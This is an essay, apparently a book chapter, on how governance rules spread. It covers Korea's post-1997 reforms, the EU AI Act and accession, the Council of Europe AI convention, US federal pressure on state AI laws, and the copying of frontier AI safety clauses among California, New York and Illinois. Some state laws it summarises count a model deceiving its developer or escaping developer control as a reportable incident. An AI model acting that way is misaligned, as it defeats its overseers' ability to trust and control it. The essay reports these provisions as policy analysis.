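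Korea made several changes to its corporate governance rules within about two years. In February 1998 the stock exchange began requiring listed companies to fill a quarter of their board seats with outside directors. That December parliament made it easier for small shareholders to sue directors and introduced cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate so that a minority can elect a director. A committee published a governance code in 1999. A law passed at the end of that year required companies with assets above two trillion won to fill half their board seats with outside directors and set up an audit committee.

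Korea repaid the Fund in August 2001, almost three years early, which ended the lender's leverage over it. The board rules stayed, and parliament later tightened them, so that large companies have needed a majority of outside directors since 2004. Cumulative voting, the provision that most threatened the controlling families, was seldom used because the 1998 law allowed companies to opt out in their articles of association, and most large ones did. Parliament removed the opt-out for the largest companies only in August 2025, after years of complaints from Korean small investors that weak governance kept share prices low.

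Some evidence suggests that the surviving rules mattered. In *The effect of board structure on firm value* (2012), Bernard Black and Woochan Kim used the two-trillion-won threshold to compare large companies, which had to change their boards, with mid-sized ones, which did not. The large companies' share prices rose relative to the others in 1999, as the reform took shape. This shows that investors expected shareholders to benefit from the new boards, but not that the directors went on to challenge anyone. Andrew Walter is more sceptical in *Governing Finance* (2008), which compares Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the crisis. He describes much of the region's adoption of international standards as "mock compliance", which is similar to decoupling, and finds it most likely where real compliance is expensive for powerful companies and hard for outsiders to check.

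Korea's reforms, too, were only partly coerced. Kim Dae-jung, who won the election, had criticised the chaebol for years, and his government used the crisis to push through changes that Korean reformers already wanted. The loan probably determined when the reforms came, but how much of them lasted seems to have depended more on who in Korea was prepared to defend them.

In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank also began a gentler scheme, the Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes. For corporate governance, World Bank staff compare a country's law and practice with the OECD's principles and grade each one on a scale from "observed" to "not observed". Governments volunteer for the assessment and decide whether to publish it. A poor grade does not by itself disqualify them from a loan, so the pressure has to come from investors who read the report and act on it. When the two institutions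 reviewed the scheme in 2005, they found that investors made little direct use of the reports. Comply-or-explain codes have the same weakness, because they also rely on investors to read what is disclosed and respond to it.

### Countries that want to join the EU

An application to join the European Union is the closest equivalent to a loan agreement for AI rules. A new member must adopt all EU law, which now includes the AI Act, and can negotiate little except the timetable. The European Commission grades each candidate's progress every year. It also pays for agreed reforms, with up to €50 billion for Ukraine and €6 billion for the western Balkans. The process has all the elements of coercion, although candidates apply voluntarily and can withdraw.

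EU candidate countries can still choose the order of their reforms. Since 2023, Ukraine's digital ministry has planned to start with voluntary tools that prepare companies for regulation and to follow them with a law modelled on the AI Act. Candidates have little to do on general-purpose AI models before accession. The Commission itself enforces that part of the Act, so a candidate has no use for its own enforcement system, and none of the candidates has a frontier developer to regulate. Early alignment mostly means setting up national authorities for AI systems used in areas such as hiring and credit.

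Earlier EU enlargements give some idea of how well countries comply once they have been admitted. Ulrich Sedelmeier found in *After conditionality* (2008) that the eastern European countries that joined in 2004 broke EU law less often in their first four years of membership than most older members did. *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2008), by Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib, examined labour law in four of the new members. Parliaments there had enacted the EU directives fairly well, but courts and inspectors often failed to apply them, and Falkner and Treib called this group a "world of dead letters". The two findings are compatible because accession pressure is good at producing statutes, which the Commission can count, but weaker at producing the inspectorates needed to enforce them.

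### The AI Act and foreign providers

Most governments are not candidates for EU membership, so the AI Act affects them indirectly, through companies. A company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has duties under the Act wherever it is based, and a provider outside the Union generally has to appoint a representative inside it. For AI systems, the Act also covers foreign providers and users if people in the Union use the system's output. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the strictest duties fall mainly on foreign companies.

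The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term Brussels effect for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either because companies apply them worldwide or because other states enact them. Scholars and policy analysts disagree about whether this is coercion. ITIF, a think tank critical of EU digital regulation, argues that it is in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, and its best evidence comes from data protection. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to another country only if the Commission decides that the country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Japan already had a data protection law but had to accept supplementary rules to get approval. Kenya, India and South Africa passed European-style laws and did not get it. None of these countries had a vote on the rules they were copying. A study that ITIF cites found that digital trade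 rose by up to 14 percent in countries that the Commission had approved.

The case against calling the EU's influence coercion is that the EU regulates its own market, as every state does, and would want these rules even if foreigners ignored them. Sellers can stay away. Meta, for example, withheld some of its AI models from European users in 2024. Foreign governments lose nothing by declining to copy the EU, and many copy it because they have few experts of their own and a finished text is available, which is emulation. On this view, "coercion" is a hostile name for the influence of a large market. But coercion as Simmons and colleagues define it can be unintended, so the absence of a threat does not settle the matter.

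Under the data protection rules, a company's ability to move data freely depends on what its government has enacted, so the government is under pressure to legislate. The AI Act has no equivalent of the data protection decisions. A Brazilian or Canadian developer has to meet the Act's requirements to sell in Europe whatever its government has enacted, and that government gains almost no market access by passing a similar law. (The Act does allow agreements under which testing bodies abroad may certify high-risk systems for the EU market.) The Act therefore sets a condition for companies but mostly serves as an example for governments. "Coercive" describes data protection decisions and accession fairly well, but it is too strong a word for the Act's effect on other states.

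*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that matter in AI policy but host no frontier developer. At the end of July 2026, none of the other 19 had placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. If access to the European market forced governments to copy the EU's AI Act, some of them should have copied this duty by now. The sample excludes the American states and the Act is still new, so the finding may not hold for long. It also doesn't show whether developers choose to apply the EU's requirements worldwide, which depends on costs.

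### The Council of Europe convention

The EU can also use a treaty to influence other states' AI rules. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation of 46 states, concerned mainly with human rights, and all 27 EU members belong to it. In 2022 it began to draft a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU's governments authorised the Commission to negotiate on their behalf, aiming to keep the convention compatible with the AI Act. Under the draft negotiating position, the Commission would seek a risk-based approach and a prominent role for technical standards, both central to the Act.

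Some legal scholars objected that matching the Council of Europe's treaty to the EU's AI Act would spread a weakness of the Act along with its rules. The EU has limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act largely as a product safety law, based on estimates of how likely and how severe a harm is. That approach works better for faulty machines than for the slow erosion of privacy or fair elections. The Council of Europe had no such limits and was drafting broader principles on equality, dignity and democratic participation. Narrowing its treaty to match the Act could therefore make the gaps harder to fill later.

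The final text, adopted in May 2024, shows both the EU's influence and its limits. It asks states to manage risks according to their severity and probability. Its definition of an AI system closely resembles the one in the AI Act, but this is weak evidence that one text shaped the other, because both definitions follow the OECD's. The EU did not get the scope it wanted. The United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies. Under the compromise, each state must apply the convention to its public authorities but may choose other "appropriate measures" for private companies.

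The convention requires very little of frontier developers. It has no separate rules for general-purpose AI models and no threshold of computing power, and it does not oblige developers to publish a safety framework or report serious incidents. A state could ratify it and leave every frontier developer on its territory roughly as free as before. The convention has also spread less widely than its drafters hoped. Schwab and colleagues count five Latin American states among the eleven non-member states that negotiated it, and none from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Joining brings a state no loan and no market access, so the convention mainly spreads a vocabulary.

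### Washington against the states

Pressure can also stop a rule from spreading. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump sought much of the same result by executive order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme and told the Commerce Department to publish a list of such laws by 11 March 2026.

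Little of this happened on time. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January, but no other agency met the March deadline, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, noted in June. The Commerce Department had still not released its list in late April, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Federal Trade Commission waited until July to ask for comments on a draft statement that federal policy can override a law like Colorado's, and the privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no such power.

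The order's provision on broadband money is the part that most resembles an IMF condition. The broadband programme had about $21 billion left over after paying for new networks, and the states wanted it. The agency in charge was to explain by March how states could spend it and which states were ineligible, but postponed the guidance (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*). At the end of June the agency's head promised it "this summer" (Roll Call, 2026, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*). In September the administration released some of the money for another round of building, but on the last day of that month six senators from both parties were still asking for the rest of the guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). California, which has the best-known frontier AI law, accepted its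 broadband funding in November. The conditions it disputed concerned net neutrality and telephone service (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

No state is publicly known to have lost money over an AI law. The delay has held back funds from states with and without AI laws, so it gives a legislature little reason to drop a particular bill. It may still have made some legislators cautious, since nobody knew which laws would be on the list.

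### Colorado, Utah and the states that went ahead

The administration's main intervention in court concerned a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and on 24 April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Three days later a judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. On 14 May, before any court had ruled on the merits, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed many of the safety and testing requirements.

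The lawsuit probably hastened a retreat from the law that was already under way. The governor had expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024, business groups had campaigned against it, and the legislature had postponed it in 2025, months before the executive order. It is also unclear how much the order itself contributed. Jenner & Block points out that the Justice Department's announcement did not mention the task force, and that its complaint did not argue that the law interfered with trade between states, one of the main grounds the order had suggested. The Justice Department has since backed xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), though neither law is a frontier safety rule.

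Federal pressure had its clearest effect on frontier safety in Utah, without a lawsuit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had introduced a bill to require frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. On 12 February the White House sent the Republican leader of the state senate a one-sentence memo calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), contains no legal argument and does not mention money. The bill never came to a vote. By April officials had also asked lawmakers in other Republican states to change their bills, according to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026). Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to the president to object, as Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported.

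Democratic states kept pursuing AI rules after the executive order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois legislators passed their bill almost unanimously in 2026. The Illinois bill's sponsor told the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent" (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some sponsors were Republicans.

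Coercion theory predicts this pattern, since a Republican leader in Utah needs the goodwill of a Republican White House far more than a Democratic governor does. The formal instruments have had less effect than the memo because they are slow and their legal basis is in doubt. Congress, by contrast, can override state law outright by passing a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep stricter rules, and no version had become law by early December.

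The administration's own position has also shifted. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find software vulnerabilities. The White House then considered requiring a government review of such models before release, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary, according to CSIS. Federal officials were setting up their own safety checks on frontier models while pressing states not to legislate.

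### Trade pressure on European rules

Abroad, the US government has used trade threats to press for changes to digital rules. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies, and in August he also threatened to limit chip exports. In November the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the EU that it would have to soften its digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. In December the US trade representative named European companies that might face restrictions in retaliation. This is coercion, because a trade benefit depends on a government changing its law.

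US pressure had one clear success. Canada withdrew its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But a tax on a few American companies is easy to give up, and the EU has repealed none of its main digital laws.

The EU has postponed parts of the AI Act, but domestic reasons were enough to explain the delay without American pressure. The think tank CEPA lists several from mid-2025. Technical standards were still in draft, some member states had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act, and Sweden's prime minister was already calling for a pause. European politicians also feared falling behind the United States. That fear reflects competition rather than coercion, though a tariff threat probably strengthened it. The timing of the separate parts is stronger evidence against American pressure as the cause. American frontier developers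 had most to gain from a delay to the duties on general-purpose models, but those duties took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025, although CEPA had expected them to slip by a year or two.

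## Copying: how the same AI safety clauses reached several laws

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws while the federal government was pressing states not to legislate, so coercion cannot explain why the three laws are so alike. Their wording suggests copying. Katelouzou and Siems traced borrowing among stewardship codes by looking for long identical strings of words, and the method also works on statutes. California and Illinois both treat it as a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The phrase appears in both a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the two legislatures are very unlikely to have written it independently.

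### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

Companies wrote the first versions of much of this content before any of these laws existed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and listed the protections the company would need before it went ahead with a model at each level. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments had some part in this from the start, since Britain asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

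At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies jointly committed to this practice. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and hold back any model whose risk they could not keep below that level. CSIS thinks the text has a light touch because it was negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The commitments gave legislators a list of practices that most leading developers had already publicly accepted.

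### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 a few months before Seoul, and it went well beyond a duty to publish. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found these requirements too burdensome at the time.

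SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost at least $100 million. The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure is still in the laws of all three states.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and he asked a group of experts for a more evidence-based framework. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended incident reporting, third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and more openness about safety practices.

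### How SB 53 shrank

Wiener already had a smaller bill in progress, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July 2025 he expanded it to follow the experts' report. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of the bill. Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, openly describes the bill as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments and links to the Seoul text. Most borrowing among the stewardship codes, by contrast, went unacknowledged.

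The legislature then cut the bill back. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) lists the changes of 5 September:

- The strictest duties now applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer.
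- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of models they use only internally. They send summaries to the state in confidence.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the resulting bill and wrote to legislators that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". That July, Anthropic had published a proposal for a transparency law, written for legislators to use, with a suggested revenue cutoff of around $100 million. About a week later, a committee added a $100 million cutoff to SB 53. This may be a coincidence, since the committee said the cutoff was meant to spare start-ups.

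Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected. They pointed out that a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model, and that the governor's own experts had warned against thresholds based on company size. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

Two of the later changes help trace where other states got their text, because the drafters could easily have chosen differently. In July, SB 53 still called the required document a "safety and security protocol", as SB 1047 had, and defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people. By September, it called the document a "frontier AI framework" and had lowered the number to 50.

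### New York's rewrite

New York's RAISE Act began with the older wording. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, required a "safety and security protocol", set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of $100 million, as SB 1047 had done. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores wanted developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents.

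The bill no longer included the review or the protection for employees when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Bores explained that existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower clause would have done. The bill still banned developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its whole text with California's. In New York, the governor can sign a bill in return for a second bill that amends it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislative leaders won back some of what she wanted to remove, and she signed on 19 December. The amended law has California's "frontier AI framework", its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries and its $500 million revenue test. The amendments removed the ban on releasing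 dangerous models and the coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

New York kept some of its own text. Developers there have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also file statements about their ownership and pay fees to fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Kodama and Chen (2026) write in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that New York also requires a more detailed framework than California does.

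### Illinois and the bills that followed

In early 2026 Illinois legislators were considering at least five frontier AI bills besides SB 315, which became law. Some were plainly copied from California's SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026) took the California law's title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and renamed CalCompute "ILCompute". SB 3261 repeated California's formal findings, including the statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Compared with the text of SB 53 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it omits one sentence near the end of the findings, about the California governor's report, which was not relevant to Illinois.

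SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), was a rival model. It kept the older term "safety and security protocol", and a developer that published one would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also satisfy the bill by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In May OpenAI told the state senate that it did not support the liability shield, and it joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026).

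SB 315 took its definitions from California's law and its 72-hour deadline, ownership statements, fees and scale of fines from New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois whistleblower clauses as stronger than California's, partly because employees who report concerns anonymously must get monthly updates. But Kodama and Chen quote the same requirement from the Californian statute, so this clause is largely copied too. The legislature passed the bill on 29 May and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market.

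Two other bills had not passed when CSIS compared them in June 2026. Massachusetts S. 2630 follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds for revenue and casualties. Michigan H.B. 4668 is closer to the earlier generation of bills. It covers developers that have spent at least $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million in total over a year. CSIS thinks this test was meant to cover DeepSeek. The bill requires outside audits but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

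The table compares the vetoed Californian bill with the three laws, using the amended version of RAISE.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Yes, from 2028 |
| Publication | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
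| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone's life is in imminent danger | No shorter one | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on risk | None in the act | Employees who work on risk |
| Outside audit | Every year | Optional, but developers disclose any use | Optional, but developers disclose any use | Every year from 2028 |
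| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

CSIS gives the normal deadline in Illinois as 15 days, but under the bill's text it is 72 hours.

Where California and New York differed on incident deadlines, fines and whistleblowers, Illinois took the stricter version, and it added audits that neither had. European governance codes developed in a similar way, in that the rules that spread were ones several countries had tightened in turn. From the drafting history, CSIS finds that state bills lose their most controversial provisions and grow more alike as they advance, and suggests that the signed version of SB 53 locked in a narrow model of disclosure. That describes New York and Massachusetts well, but Illinois started from the same model and built on it.

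### The audit clause

SB 1047 included annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed the bill. RAISE, as Bores introduced it, also required developers to hire auditors, who would verify compliance and report to the attorney general every year. The clause met fierce opposition, and an amendment removed it before the legislature voted.

California's SB 53 had no audit clause until 16 July 2025, when an Assembly committee voted 9 to 0 to add one over the industry's objections. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Enforcing such a law depends mostly on outsiders checking whether companies keep their own promises. The committee delayed the audit requirement until 2030 because few firms could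 yet carry out such audits, but the amendments of 5 September deleted it. The signed law only requires developers to disclose whether they used third parties.

Illinois kept the audit requirement that California dropped. Representative Daniel Didech had already included audits in his own bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Under SB 315, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, two years earlier than California had proposed. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and risks a fine of up to $1 million if it skips the audit.

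The companies' positions probably explain part of the difference between the states. In California the main trade groups opposed the bill or demanded amendments, while in Illinois both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a bill that included audits. Anthropic had also restricted its Mythos model over security risks a month before, which may have made legislators more willing to insist on audits.

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, but does not have to test the model. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to testing, because its signatories must let independent evaluators examine each new model unless it is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. CSIS groups both kinds of check as third-party evaluation, but a developer could pass the Illinois audit with a weak framework that it followed.

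The clause may return to California. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer Californian laws. One sets up a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend options on mandatory verification and on kill switches, which a bill he vetoed two years earlier would have required. Their recommendations were due on 16 November.

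### Agreement on methods, disagreement on scope

CSIS's comparison of nine texts, including the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, shows that the similarity extends beyond the three states. Besides the duties common to all nine, all but Anthropic's proposal require developers to protect their models against theft. All but the Seoul commitments and RAISE include whistleblower protection.

The texts agree much less about which models to cover. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission's AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. In the three American states, the strictest duties also depend on the developer's revenue. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The count of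 three is probably too low, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, and Kodama and Chen list Google and Anthropic among the developers that California's law covers. But the EU clearly covers more models, and it has no exemption for developers with low revenue.

The harms covered differ in a similar way. All the American bills cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. SB 53 added models that escape their developer's control, and Massachusetts, Illinois and the amended RAISE followed. The EU's Code also covers large-scale manipulation, which no American bill covers.

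CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model to US states. The first influential text was Biden's executive order, and the later ones developed side by side with many of the same people. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Code and the Californian experts' report. The same few companies commented on every draft, and some of the same advocacy groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic. This is close to normative pressure, in which rules spread through professions. The professionals in this case agree on procedure, but they have had less influence over which companies and harms a law covers, where each legislature has its own politics.

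### Copying into Congress

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation that explicitly proposed copying state laws. Under this approach, which OpenAI called "reverse federalism", Congress would write the main provisions of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 into federal law and then bar the states from regulating frontier AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran past a deadline.

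The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected mainly to the order of these steps. Congress can displace state laws in a single vote, but the tests, definitions and trained assessors the federal system would need do not yet exist, so there might be no working system at either level for some years. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a much stronger scheme modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The two companies had supported the same Illinois bill weeks earlier, so they agreed on the state template but not on what powers a federal regulator should have.

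Members of Congress were already borrowing from the states. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. CSIS found that its section on frontier AI contains the same core duties as the state laws. The draft also includes a scheme for independent verification bodies that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

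By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of this. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reviewed three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), including Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, so they keep only the first half of OpenAI's formula. Each would also let the federal government block dangerous models, a power that no state has given its regulators.

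The state laws give Congress a reason to copy them. In all three states, a developer can satisfy parts of the state law by following a federal rule that the state recognises as equivalent. Illinois will recognise a federal rule only if it also requires outside audits. If Congress passed a law that neither required outside audits nor overrode the state laws, developers would still have to meet Illinois's requirement separately.

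### AI safety institutes

Governments have copied AI safety institutes as well as clauses. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. These institutes employ technical staff who test advanced models and study how to test them better, but most have no power to demand access to a model or stop its release. Japan opened one in February 2024, Singapore in May, and South Korea and Canada in November.

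Nearly all the leading developers were American or Chinese, so these countries were not responding to a problem at home, as Britain was when it wrote the Cadbury Code. Singapore gave the title of AI safety institute to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University instead of founding a new body. This looks like emulation, since an institute with the right name gave a government a place in the new international network of institutes, and a summit every few months gave it an occasion to announce one. There were practical reasons too, because a government without its own technical staff cannot judge what companies tell it about their models.

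In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The international summits also dropped the word "safety", becoming the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India. Yet by mid-2026 CAISI had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. This is close to the reverse of decoupling, since officials changed the label to suit a new political climate but expanded the testing.

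### Why lawmakers copied

Legislators might copy a clause because it works, because a respected source recommends it, or because the companies it applies to already comply. The first reason can hardly explain the state laws so far, because neither New York nor Illinois could have seen results from California's SB 53 before acting. New York agreed to California's text in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Illinois passed its law in May 2026, and California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. Both legislatures may still have found the arguments for the clauses' design convincing without evidence of their effects.

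Respectability explains more of the copying. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the bill drew on recommendations from a well-known group of experts. Mandatory transparency now has conservative support too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Despite the experts' authority, California's legislators dropped the outside audits the group had recommended and adopted a revenue test of the kind it had warned against.

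The clauses that survived were mostly those that matched companies' existing practice. Every law requires developers to publish a framework, which most leading developers already did, while the shutdown duty and the largest fines disappeared. The Secure AI Project argued for SB 53 on the ground that it required little of large companies compared with what they were already doing. New York was an exception because it removed a duty to hold back models that were too dangerous, which developers had promised at Seoul to do. Illinois was another because it required annual compliance audits, which were not standard practice anywhere.

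A better explanation may be that legislators copied what the companies would accept, rather than what they already did. A requirement to publish a framework lets the developer decide what counts as too dangerous, whereas a release ban would let a court second-guess that decision. The difference is smaller in practice because all three states can fine a developer for not following its own framework, which makes a written promise to hold back dangerous models enforceable. But the company can change that promise, and in Illinois it then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

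Better evidence could separate these explanations. If legislators are learning, they should change their laws after results come in, for example by shortening the 15-day deadline if California's first summary shows that reports arrived too late to be useful. If they follow prestige, they should copy California's clauses even where New York's or Illinois's are stricter, and whether or not companies object. Dated drafts and lobbying letters would show whether clauses tend to disappear soon after companies complain, as the audit clause did in California. The audit clause will also be the most informative case in the next few years. If Michigan keeps it, or California restores it against the companies' wishes, company consent matters less than it has appeared to so far.

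## Competition between jurisdictions

Legislators listen to companies partly because companies can leave or threaten to. In August 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, OpenAI warned Senator Wiener that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. A legislature that believes such a warning has to consider rival jurisdictions' rules, and it may weaken a rule it would otherwise have kept. But competition can also make rules stricter. The effect depends largely on whether companies are choosing where to locate or where to sell.

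### How rivalry lowers or raises a standard

Competition between stock exchanges has lowered standards for shareholder voting rights. Hong Kong's exchange had long required shareholders' votes to be proportional to their shares. In 2013 it refused to make an exception for Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, whose senior managers wanted the right to nominate most of the board, so Alibaba listed in New York the next year in what was then the largest initial public offering in history. Hong Kong began to admit technology companies with unequal voting rights in April 2018, Singapore followed two months later, and Britain relaxed its own rule in 2021.

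Companies can also help strict rules spread, as carmakers did with exhaust limits. California set stricter limits than other American states, and carmakers built cars that met them because the California market was too large to give up. They then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, and Anu Bradford's Brussels effect applies the idea to the EU.

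Alibaba could avoid Hong Kong's voting rule by listing elsewhere, but a carmaker could not avoid California's emissions limits by moving its factory, because the limits applied to every car sold in the state. Most AI safety rules work like California's limits. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever the developer is based, so competition between jurisdictions should put less pressure on it than it put on Hong Kong's rule.

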